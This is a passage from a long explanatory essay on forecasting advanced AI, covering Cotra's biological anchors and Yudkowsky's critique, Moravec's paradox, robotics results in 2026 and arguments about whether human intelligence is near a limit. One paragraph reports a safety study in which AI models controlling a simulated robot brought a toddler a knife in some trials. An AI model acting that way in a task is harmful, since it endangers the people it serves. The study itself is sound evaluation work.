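F is the 10¹⁶ FLOP that the model uses per second of experience. D is the number of examples it needs to learn from, which Cotra expected to grow roughly as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, similar to the number of synapses in a brain. H, the effective horizon length, is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse, which is about a second for predicting the next word but could be years for running a company.

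Cotra was least certain about the horizon, H, and used three ranges with medians of 32 seconds, 9 hours and 1 year. The longest range allows for abilities such as mastering a new skill over several months. Evolution could select for those only over a generation, and a machine might need training episodes almost as long. With a horizon of 9 hours (about 32,000 seconds) and about 10¹⁴ examples, the total is 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 10¹⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

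The last anchor treats the human genome as what evolution trained. The genome holds about 750 million bytes, so Cotra gave the model 750 million parameters and a horizon of 1 to 32 years. The idea is that evolution searched among short recipes for large brains, and engineers might learn to do the same. Cotra was sceptical, partly because a mouse's genome is as large as a person's. The same method implied that it should have cost about $2.25 million to train a model the size of a small animal's brain that could quickly learn unfamiliar games, but nobody had managed to make one.

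| Anchor | Median training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

### From computation to a date

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of the forecast by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. The medium-horizon training run would therefore have cost $300 quadrillion. Cotra expected three trends to bring it within reach, which the research group Epoch AI summarises:

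- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years.
- The price of computation would halve every two and a half years, levelling off after a millionfold fall.
- Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

If both halvings take two and a half years, each happens ten times in 25 years, and together they cut the cost by a factor of about a million. The run would then cost around $300 billion, or 1% of American GDP in 2025. So on this anchor's median, somebody could afford to train transformative AI by about 2045.

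Combining all the anchors gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Although the anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion, the choice among them affected the result relatively little. When Alexander changed the weights and several economic assumptions in Cotra's spreadsheet, the median moved only to about 2065. When affordable computation grows exponentially, a tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by just a few years, while the effect of an error in the growth rate accumulates every year.

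### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in a December 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. His main example is a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who put the brain at about 10¹³ operations a second, extrapolated the growth of computing power and predicted human-level AI by 2010. Computers had reached that speed by then, but no one had built human-level AI.

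In passages that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Yudkowsky compares forecasting AI from the brain's computation with forecasting it from the brain's energy use. Nobody would expect human-level AI in the year that engineers first supplied a computer with the 20 watts the brain uses, because people know how differently chips and neurons use energy. Yudkowsky thinks that chips and neurons use computation just as differently, and that people miss this only because they don't know how the brain computes or how the first human-level AI will. He argues that not knowing either is no reason to expect both to need the same amount of computation, since "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". The objection applies equally to forecasts based on evolution, because natural selection and research are very different ways to design a mind.

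Yudkowsky also objected to the assumption that better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power a task requires. On that assumption, researchers using 2006 methods could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program of 2016, with 8 to 16 times its computing power. But in 2006 researchers were only just learning to train networks with more than a few layers, so the extra power would not have helped. Yudkowsky expected the first human-level AI to come from an approach that Cotra's model did not describe, and probably well before 2050.

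Moravec counted only the computation needed to run a mind and left out the computation needed to train it. Cotra's forecast corrects this, but the correction doesn't do much to answer the wider complaint. Moravec could not have known in 1988 that training would take more computation than running the mind, and Cotra might have been missing something equally important.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, gave a better reply. He would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously if AI had steadily improved as it used more power and had begun to show insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses. Computation, unlike power consumption, does have something like this record. There is also some reason to expect AI's computing needs to resemble the brain's, because researchers partly modelled neural networks on the brain and train them on many of the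 tasks that brains perform.

The researcher Carl Shulman argued that faster computers cause much of the progress in algorithms, because researchers can try more ideas and tend to find methods that suit the machines they have. Christiano's figures for chess partly support this. A team with a modern chess program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by much more than a factor of 1,000. However, the old programs could not reach the strength of modern ones on any realistic computer. So Yudkowsky was right that new algorithms do more than reduce the computation needed to match old ones, but Shulman may still be right that they tend to appear soon after the computation to run them becomes available.

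If Shulman is right, anchors make sense as rough upper limits. Engineers will match the brain once they have similar computation if its algorithm is about the best there is, and sooner if it is a poor one. Cotra used evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP mainly as such a limit, giving a 90% chance that the true requirement was no higher. On the blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky likewise stresses that even the most demanding anchors will probably become affordable this century.

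### Whether evolution was lucky

A ceiling based on evolution assumes that the evolution of intelligence on Earth was not a fluke. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this assumption in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They test the argument that if a blind process produced human intelligence, engineers who can copy and improve on that process should be able to do the same.

The difficulty is an observation selection effect. Suppose that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in a million of the planets that have animals. Everyone who wonders how intelligence evolved would still live on a planet where it did, just as they would if it evolved on every planet with animals. But at one in a million, an engineer who reran evolution from the first neurons would need a million attempts on average, which would take 10⁴⁷ FLOP instead of 10⁴¹.

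Philosophers disagree about how much people can learn from the fact that they exist. Under the self-indication assumption, their existence favours theories with more observers, so it is good evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Under the main alternative, the self-sampling assumption, it is hardly any evidence of this, provided the universe is large enough to contain some observers even if intelligence rarely evolves.

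Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for evidence that does not depend on this dispute, such as the intelligence of octopuses, since humans could have evolved whether or not octopuses learned to solve puzzles. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system, yet both lineages evolved complex learning. Crows and apes also became good problem-solvers separately. Evolving clever animals from ones with simple nervous systems therefore probably did not take unusual luck. Luck may have been needed earlier, for instance at the origin of life, but engineers do not have to repeat those steps. It may also have been needed between apes and humans, a step that only one lineage has taken.

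They also use a model of timing by the physicist Brandon Carter. If evolution had to pass through several very unlikely steps, and happened to complete all of them while the planet was habitable, the steps would tend to be spread across the whole period. With n such steps in a period T, the chance that a particular one took less than a short time t is about

n × t / T

The human lineage split from the chimpanzees' about 7 million years ago. With five hard steps in 5 billion years, the chance of a hard step taking so little time is 0.7%, which suggests that going from ape to human was not one of them. The chance rises to 4% if the count starts from the first monkeys, some 40 million years ago. This is moderate evidence against a hard step, and it is weaker still if something else, such as climate, held the step back until recently.

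The selection effect does not apply to the lifetime anchor, since well over a hundred million babies are born every year and nearly all who survive grow up to be intelligent. But each starts with a genome that took all of evolution to produce.

### Learning from little data

By the age of 13, a child has typically heard fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many. Cotra had earlier estimated that a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read the 300 billion tokens used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and that AlphaStar had 10,000 lifetimes of experience.

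People learn from more than words. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that the senses deliver about a million bits a second after compression, or 10¹⁵ bits in a billion seconds. Llama 3's training text comes to roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁴ bits, so by this measure a person receives more data than the model. But people who are blind from birth receive much less and still learn to talk and reason as well as anyone else. The extra data may help, but it can't be the main explanation.

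The genome is a better candidate. Cotra suggests that babies may be born with a sense of what faces look like, how objects behave and how languages work. The genome holds only 750 million bytes, or 6 billion bits, and the synapses of an adult brain store perhaps a hundred thousand times more, so it can't list the brain's connections. It can still specify the brain's general layout, its learning rules and what a baby finds interesting. Finding such a compact starting point may have taken a great deal of computation, because evolution had to try an enormous number of worse ones first. The size of the genome therefore shows how compact a good starting point can be, but not how much computation it takes to find one.

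Engineers have shown that machines can learn some things from about as many words as a human learns from. In 2023 the BabyLM Challenge, a competition for researchers, limited entrants to at most 100 million words. The best models did about as well on grammar tests as some models trained on thousands of times more text, but had learned far less about the world. Much of the trillions of words used in ordinary training may go towards learning more facts than any one person knows.

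Cannell thinks the brain is close to the best possible learning machine on several measures. *Brain Efficiency* infers that human-level AI will use "compute & data in predictable brain like ways" and will need something like an upbringing. The prediction about data has been poor so far. Language models became useful by training on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, which was possible because developers could copy text from the internet almost for free.

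The human brain proves that far better learning from small amounts of data is possible, which is encouraging for anyone working on problems where data are scarce. It does not show that nothing could learn from even less. Selection did favour quick learners, because a long childhood is dangerous. But a human body needs well over a decade to grow anyway, and the child gains experience throughout that time, so a brain that could learn everything in two years would have been of limited use.

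### The forecast after six years

In February 2026, Alexander published *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten, revisiting Cotra's forecast. He no longer found a median in the 2050s plausible, and by then most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

Most of the inputs had held up well. Cotra had roughly foreseen how fast the price of computation would fall and how much companies would spend, at a time when the largest training runs cost a few million dollars. The serious mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was closer to 200%. Over five years, they improved by a factor of 243 instead of 3.7. Including the growth in computation, the resources for training AI grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6.

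Cotra had based the estimate mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this halving time to two or three years, reasoning that progress would be harder on a broad task than on a narrow benchmark. Later research suggested instead that progress is slow on tasks where researchers have already made the easy improvements, and much faster at the frontier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates for language models, with halving times of six to eight months. Cotra had said that the estimate of algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model.

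In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model that allowed for AI speeding up its own development. The new model's median forecast was 2043. In 2025 the forecaster John Crox replaced its growth rates with measured ones, and this change alone moved the forecast to 2030.

The mistake was therefore not in the biology, but the biological numbers may still be wrong. They are estimates of how much computation a transformative AI requires, which nobody will know until somebody trains one. The world economy has not yet accelerated as it did in the Industrial Revolution, so for now we can rule out only the lowest estimates.

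Training Google's PaLM in 2022 took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as Epoch AI notes, which is more than a human brain performs in a lifetime. Training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶. Developers seldom publish such figures, but if the largest runs have kept growing by 3.6 times a year, they reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026. Cotra's anchors assume the algorithms of 2020. At a rate of three times a year, algorithms have become about 1,100 times more efficient since then, so the largest runs are equivalent to roughly 3 × 10³⁰ of Cotra's FLOP. That is a few hundred times the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ and about a third of the short-horizon anchor's 10³¹.

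Astral Codex Ten argues that events have also ruled out the short-horizon anchor. Its evidence is from METR, a group that measures AI systems by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. By early 2026 the best systems could do many tasks that take people hours, but they were still not transformative. However, METR measures the length of tasks a finished system can do, while Cotra's horizon is how long it takes to get feedback during training. Developers trained these systems largely to predict the next word, which gives immediate feedback, and then on problems whose answers a computer can check fairly quickly. If that training is enough to produce a system that can work for hours, it is evidence *for* the short horizon, because it shows that skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones.

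Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was probably too late. His reasoning has held up less well, since most of the progress came from making the existing kind of neural network larger and more efficient. Alexander counts one break in the trend, around 2024, when developers found that models solve harder problems if they use more computation to reason before answering. Whether this is the sort of new approach Yudkowsky had in mind is partly subjective. It used computation in a way Cotra had not modelled, but it added to the old approach rather than replacing it.

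By 2022, Cotra had already moved the median forecast to 2040. A reader of Astral Codex Ten counted about five reasons for the update, none of which was simply that algorithms were improving faster. One was that Cotra had lowered the bar to an AI that could take over AI research, which would lead to the rest. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would do nearly all AI research and development by the end of the year. Within about two months, Cotra wrote there that the accompanying forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

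Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find that prediction markets and models based on computation now put human-level AI in the 2030s, whereas five years earlier most forecasts pointed to the middle of the century. They warn that these methods have no record of settled forecasts to show which to trust. Many newer forecasts extrapolate from what AI systems can already do, such as the length of the tasks they complete, so they need no estimate of how much computation a brain or a worm performs.

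## Movement and perception: abilities with a long evolutionary history

Animals see, walk and grasp, so nobody argues from evolution that machines cannot do these things. But an ability's evolutionary history may still help to predict how hard it is to build. If natural selection has refined an ability for hundreds of millions of years, people should be very good at it, and engineers should struggle to build machines that match them. People are probably bad at abilities that are recent or that never affected how many offspring anyone left, so machines should surpass them easily there. This argument is more modest than LeConte's, because it is only about the order in which machines acquire abilities, not which ones they can never have.

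In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. AI researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. Moravec's explanation, which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, is that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience of the world, while abstract thought is "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". On this view, reasoning seems hard only because people have not had time to get good at it.

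Moravec (1984) recalls in *Robots That Rove* that, almost on the first try, the first AI programs played games and proved theorems nearly as well as people, but when researchers attached cameras and arms to more powerful computers, the machines could only sometimes find and grab a bright block on a dark table. The Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot of the 1970s, spent about 15 minutes planning each metre of its journey and took five hours to cross a large room.

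Some years later, Moravec estimated in *The Universal Robot* that an average computer was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

Moravec's own forecasts did not follow his paradox. In the same essay, he expected robots that could clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals between 2000 and 2010, and robots that reasoned like people only in the 2030s. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, called the missing household robots the "one big exception" to the success of his near-term projections. He had expected a billion operations a second to be enough for those robots. One H100 chip now performs about a million times as many, so a shortage of computing power can't be the main reason robots still don't cook.

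### The order in which machines acquired abilities

The dates below are rough, because they depend on what counts as a competent performance.

| Ability | Age | Machines reached competent human level | What engineers could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A few thousand years | 1940s | Complete rules |
| Chess | About 1,500 years | 1970s (beat the world champion in 1997) | Complete rules |
| Recognising objects and faces | Hundreds of millions of years | About 2015 | Millions of labelled photographs |
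| Language | At least 100,000 years | Early 2020s | Trillions of words |
| Walking on rough ground | About 370 million years | Early 2020s | Simulated practice |
| Driving | About 140 years, but uses much older skills | 2020s, in some cities | Years of road tests, and simulation |
| Programming | About 80 years | Mid-2020s | Public code and automatic tests |
| Handling unfamiliar objects in a home | About 60 million years for grasping hands | Not yet | Little data |

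Arithmetic and chess fit Moravec's argument well. The 2026 paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* says that it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that plays chess far better than Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player of recent times.

Vision fits this pattern badly, although it is one of the oldest abilities in the table and Moravec used it as a main example of what machines could not do. In 2012 a neural network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs made far fewer mistakes than earlier programs, and by 2015 the best networks slightly outperformed a trained person on the same test. In 2018 Jonathon Phillips and colleagues found that the best face-recognition program did about as well as the best forensic examiners. Narayanan points out that researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind these networks by the 1980s, before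 Moravec's book appeared. They lacked fast enough chips and enough labelled photographs.

Evolutionary age also predicts the wrong order for bodily skills. Four-legged animals have walked on land for some 370 million years, while primates have had grasping hands for only about 60 million, and human ancestors have made stone tools for about 3 million. On age alone, hands should have been easier to match than legs, but they have been harder. Animals controlled their limbs long before primates had hands, but that doesn't explain the difference, because walking builds on the same history.

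Language only partly fits the argument. It evolved recently, and machines mastered it before housework, as the argument predicts, but they mastered it after object recognition, which is a thousand times older. To explain the later arrival of language, one could say that selection for it may have been unusually strong, since nearly every child learns to talk, or that understanding it may require older knowledge of the physical world. Both explanations are plausible, but they adjust the argument to fit a result that was already known. A simpler explanation is that learning to recognise objects took about a million photographs, whereas learning to converse took hundreds of billions of words and the chips to process them.

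### Erdil's version

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, published in December 2024, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI makes a more careful version of the argument. Erdil (2024) argues that an ability's age alone does not make it hard for computers to match, because basic communication is very old but computers exchange information far faster than people do. Selection must also have strongly favoured improvements in the ability. Erdil thinks there was little pressure to improve communication until human culture developed, because an animal gains little from communicating well with others that communicate badly. Seeing and moving, by contrast, were both ancient and valuable.

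Erdil then considers the role of data. An AI system's performance depends on its computation, data and algorithms. Leading systems already use at least as much computation as a brain and much more data, so wherever people still do better, the brain must have better algorithms. These should mostly be for abilities that were under strong selection for a long time. Engineers can make up for worse algorithms with more data, so Erdil expects them to automate a task early if the abilities it needs were under little selection and data are plentiful. Erdil admits that this assumes there were still better designs for selection to reach. If selection had reached the best design quickly, the extra time would have made no difference.

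Erdil also suggests using differences between people as a rough measure of past selection. One mathematician can be ten times as productive as another, whereas nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as their neighbour's. Long, strong selection leaves almost everybody good at a task, which makes it look easy. So the first tasks to be automated should be those at which the best people far outperform typical people with the same amount of training.

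On this basis, Erdil expected AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, writing, music and digital art relatively early, along with parts of senior management. The work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would be automated later. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but Erdil did not include them in this later group because their jobs need little dexterity.

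The list has held up well so far. AI systems have proved conjectures that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) reported in *Project Fetch* that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times faster at a set of robot-dog tasks than the fastest team of Anthropic employees had been in August 2025. The employees were not robotics experts, and an early obstacle was working out how to connect to the robot, so this was partly a test of programming. Ilie and colleagues add that language models are far from solving robotics. However, Erdil's forecast was not very risky, because a week before the essay appeared, OpenAI had announced o3, a model with large gains in mathematics and programming.

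Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about how to measure differences in human ability. One thought that walking seems easy only because nobody remembers learning it, and that Olympic gymnasts show how much physical ability varies. Another replied that an ordinary 30-year-old could walk a marathon in about nine hours, 4.5 times the record of about two hours, but could not beat a top chess player even with 4.5 times as long to think.

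The marathon example shows that the size of the gap between typical and excellent people depends on the scale. If the measure is who wins, the ordinary 30-year-old loses to the champion every time in both running and chess. Nobody has a common scale for the two, so the gap is at best a weak guide.

Erdil's later essay for Epoch AI, *What AI can currently do is not the story*, describes the argument from the paradox as reasoning from first principles. It contrasts this with extrapolating from what current systems can do, which has often failed. In 2013, for example, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected automation to depend on whether programmers could plan for every contingency, but machine learning soon made such planning unnecessary.

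### What robots could do in 2026

Robots are now good at moving themselves around. In 2022 Takahiro Miki and colleagues at ETH Zurich sent a four-legged robot up a Swiss mountain path, and it reached the top in slightly less time than is recommended for hikers. It had learned to walk in simulation. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, also used simulation to train the movement controller described in *Introducing Helix 02*, running more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) suggests that the real test is doing laundry.

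*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviews robots' performance task by task for Epoch AI. Robots that only have to get somewhere already deliver food, inspect pipelines and carry passengers on public roads. Most robots that have to handle objects are still in the laboratory, except for those doing simple jobs in controlled surroundings. Handling objects is harder partly because it requires more precision. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. Contact forces are also hard to simulate accurately.

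The research papers show the same dependence on familiar conditions. *RxBrain* (2026) reports 100 trials on each of three tasks, using real robots trained on those tasks. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) reports one entry's official score on a test of 50 simulated kitchen tasks.

| Task | Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Workplace designed around the robot | Over 99% |
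| Folding napkins | One type of item, for 24 hours | 99.4% |
| Setting a table (*RxBrain*) | Robot trained on the task | 97% |
| Folding jeans and other harder clothes | Laboratory | 75% |
| Picking up rubbish (*RxBrain*) | Robot trained on the task | 68% |
| Tidying, making beds and folding towels | 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% |
| Using keys and similar challenges | Robot trained on each task | 52% |
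| Kitchen tasks (*LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300*) | Simulation, 1,500 attempts | 23.6% |

The simulated robot opened a drawer in 73% of attempts but turned off the stove in only 13%, and it never managed to fetch toasted bread. *RoboCasa365* (2026), which introduced these kitchens, reports that another system set bowls on the edge of the microwave or dropped them just short of it, and picked up pans without reliably tipping the food onto a plate. *EvoTER* (2026), which combines a reasoning model with ordinary robot tools and a library of skills learned from experience, did better but still had trouble with new tasks. It completed 79% of the multi-step tasks in its familiar set and 66% of those in the unfamiliar one.

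Figure itself published the result from 30 homes, in September 2026, but the test was fairly strict. The robots had practised the same three tasks elsewhere, but they had never been in these homes, and the toys, towels and bedding were new to them. 腾讯科技 (Tencent Technology) explains in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* that a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task without a safety intervention by a person. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, sees progress but also a substantial gap between the results and dependable housework.

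Forecasters have often expected that gap to close soon. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) quotes an analyst who said in 1983 that the market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, October 2026) describes a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoids for a home-cleaning service.

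Bhamidipaty and colleagues also compared how Claude models behaved in written scenarios with how they behaved when controlling a simulated robot in the same situations. The models nearly always acted safely in the written scenarios. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers chose scenarios likely to expose failures, so the rates are not typical, but Moravec would have expected the models to do worse with the robot than in writing.

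### Rival explanations

A bad robot body would make every manual task hard, however long ago the required abilities evolved. Letting a person control the robot tests whether its body is the problem. If the person succeeds, the body is good enough for the task. Surgeons have operated through robotic arms for more than two decades, mostly without any sense of touch. In 2024, researchers at Stanford cooked a multi-course meal by remotely controlling Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed robot that cost about $32,000 to build. Hardware still matters indirectly, because collecting data is slow with expensive robots that break.

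Danger explains some delays in deployment. Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, and it could not release a car that was right only 95% of the time. But robots also fail at folding towels, where mistakes are harmless. Small errors add up over a long task. Figure's tidying task involved 13 to 15 toys, and a robot that put away each toy correctly 96% of the time would get all of a set of 14 right only 56% of the time.

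Narayanan's main objection is that the paradox may come from how researchers choose examples. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging the brightness of an image or playing noughts and crosses. Others, such as predicting hit songs, are hard for both. Researchers seldom discuss either kind, and leaving them out makes human and machine difficulty look like opposites. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, called the idea a myth in 1983. A fair test would use a broad list of tasks chosen in advance, and Narayanan says nobody has run one.

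Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is a separate, recent skill, because reasoning about the real world draws on what animal brains learned much earlier. Early reasoning programs worked in closed domains such as chess and failed outside them. The recent proofs don't show whether this view is right, because mathematics also has fixed rules and a program can check the answers.

### Evolutionary age or lack of data

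*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) attributes much of the problem to training on fixed collections of text, images and video, which do not let a system learn by acting. The table of abilities mostly fits an explanation based on data. Machines learned to see and walk, both ancient abilities, once photographs and simulations were plentiful. They have not mastered handling objects, which evolved later than both, and data on it are scarce.

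Figure's test supports this more directly because it included a control. The company trained two models with the same design on the same examples of the three tasks, but first trained one of them on Index, its large collection of human behaviour. That model succeeded in unfamiliar homes 56% of the time, compared with 9% for the other. The evolutionary age of tidying was the same for both models, so it can't explain the difference. The result also gives some support to *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026), which argues that a system could in theory learn physical intuition without a body, although having one makes it easier.

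*Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) argues that scale is not enough, because robots trained on more than a million recorded movements still fail at things a seven-year-old can do with only seven years of data. But if each recording lasts half a minute, the child has had more data than the robots. A million recordings would total about 8,300 hours, while a seven-year-old has been awake for around 30,000, all in the same body.

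Index makes the comparison less favourable to the robots. Figure says it grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second, which would add up to a seven-year-old's waking life in less than a day. This experience comes from other people's bodies and lacks the child's own sense of touch and effort, but the amount suggests that robots will need far more data than children do. Natural selection may well have given children a head start with physical skills, as Moravec supposed. But language models also need far more words than children do, and language evolved recently. The brain's advantage may therefore lie in learning generally, not only in the oldest skills.

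Two kinds of observation could show more clearly whether a skill's evolutionary age or a lack of data makes it hard for AI. The first is how soon AI masters a recent skill with little data, such as running a large company. If AI masters it long before plumbing, age matters, but if AI masters neither until somebody collects the data, age probably doesn't matter. The second is how robots' performance at an ancient skill changes as they get more data. If their success rate in unfamiliar homes keeps rising towards 99% as Index grows, lack of data was the main obstacle. If it levels off at 70% while people operating the same robots succeed nearly every time, Moravec's explanation will look much more plausible.

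## Whether human intelligence is near a limit

The argument matters most when it is applied to superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. According to the argument, more intelligence would have helped people survive, and natural selection had plenty of time to provide it, so people are probably about as intelligent as anything can be. If that is right, nobody can build a superintelligence.

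The same reasoning would have given the wrong answer three million years ago. Animals had been evolving for more than 500 million years, and the cleverest of them had brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's. Brain size in one lineage then roughly tripled. The argument therefore needs a reason why selection would have reached a limit at humans in particular.

### The physics of neurons

In 2011 the science writer Douglas Fox gave a physical reason why human intelligence may be near a limit, in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*. Evolution could make a brain cleverer by adding neurons, connecting them more densely, speeding up their signals or packing them closer together, but Fox describes a drawback to each.

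In most mammals, larger brains have larger and more widely spaced neurons. A rodent species with twice the brain mass of another has only 60% more neurons. At that rate, a rodent needs a brain about 30 times as heavy to have ten times as many neurons, and a rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a 45-kilogram brain. In primates, neurons stay small as brains get larger, so doubling the brain's mass roughly doubles the number of neurons.

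Connections are also a problem, because a brain with twice as many neurons needs four times as many connections to keep each neuron linked to the same share of the others. Large brains instead divide into specialised areas with few long links between them. This saves space but probably reduces ability somewhat, since people with more direct links between brain areas tend to score higher on IQ tests.

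Faster signals need thicker nerve fibres. Doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40% faster, because

speed ∝ √width

In a brain twice as wide, signals have to travel twice as fast to cross it in the same time, so a nerve fibre without insulation must be four times as thick. It then has 16 times the cross-section and twice the length, so it takes up 32 times the volume in a skull with only eight times the room. Most long fibres in mammals need to thicken less because they have a fatty coating called myelin, which makes speed rise in direct proportion to width. Their total volume would grow eightfold, like the skull's, but only if the larger brain had no more of them.

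Thinner fibres would let neurons sit closer together, but they are unreliable. Heat opens ion channels at random, and a thin fibre has so few channels that a single accidental opening can set off a signal. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and colleagues calculated that fibres become too noisy to be usable at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The brain's thinnest fibres probably misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than 100 times a second.

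These drawbacks make it unlikely that a small change to the human brain would make it much better. But Laughlin doubts that there is a hard limit and expects diminishing returns instead. The drawbacks are also specific to one technology, and Fox notes that engineers can switch to a new one, whereas evolution has to work with parts that are half a billion years old.

Fox warned that transistors would become unpredictable at around 10 nanometres, because their behaviour would depend on the random position of single atoms that manufacturers add to the silicon. Soon afterwards, in 2012, Intel began selling chips with a new transistor shape that removed most of this problem, because the part that switches needs few or none of these atoms.

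### Group size and cheating

In Philosophy Now, James Miles proposes two ceilings on intelligence, both based on social life. The lower one exists because clever animals are good at cheating one another. Smaller groups limit the damage, so chimpanzees rarely live in groups of more than a hundred. But advanced thought needs large groups with a division of labour, in which each generation learns from the last. Humans broke through the lower ceiling when language let culture hold groups of strangers together. They then reached the upper ceiling, Miles argues, because natural selection had nothing left to act on, so intelligence stopped rising and can never rise further, on Earth or any other planet.

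Selection continued after culture began, as the spread of milk digestion among dairy farmers shows. Even if it had stopped, intelligence would have stayed at whatever level it had reached, which need not be near the highest possible level. Miles's ceiling applies only to what the universe produces naturally. In the same article, Miles worries that advanced AI might lack compassion, not that it would be cleverer than people.

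### Doubts about unlimited intelligence

Other well-known sceptics rely much less on evolution. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) points out that temperature, space and speed all seem to be finite, and asks of human intelligence, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" We may be, but the existence of a limit is not evidence that we are near it. For example, the speed of light is about 24 million times the top speed of the fastest human sprinter.

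Kelly mainly argues that intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person can do. Engineers always face tradeoffs, so Kelly expects many kinds of machine mind, each better than people at some things but none better at everything. This is close to the opposite of the argument from evolution, because Kelly thinks engineers will invent ways of thinking that exist nowhere in biology, just as they invented aircraft with propellers and fixed wings.

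The AI researcher François Chollet also published a sceptical essay in 2017. In the summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet argues that a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture, and that people's surroundings now limit their intelligence more than their brains do. The argument has some merit, since a genius born 20,000 years ago could not have discovered calculus, but brains matter too. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee alongside their baby son, and after nine months in a human home she had not learned to speak.

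Chollet also objected that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owners almost supernatural control over their environment. Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that this is "a good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee."

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective that superintelligence would contradict the broad lessons of evolutionary theory. Hoel says no organism could be fitter than every other in every environment, both tougher than a tardigrade and a better hunter than a pack of orcas. Hoel thinks minds are similar, so improving one at some problems makes it worse at others.

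The mathematical version of this idea is David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. But nearly all of those problems are patternless noise, so a method can do better on every problem anyone cares about and worse on problems nobody will ever meet. Hoel accepts this limitation and relies on a looser principle instead.

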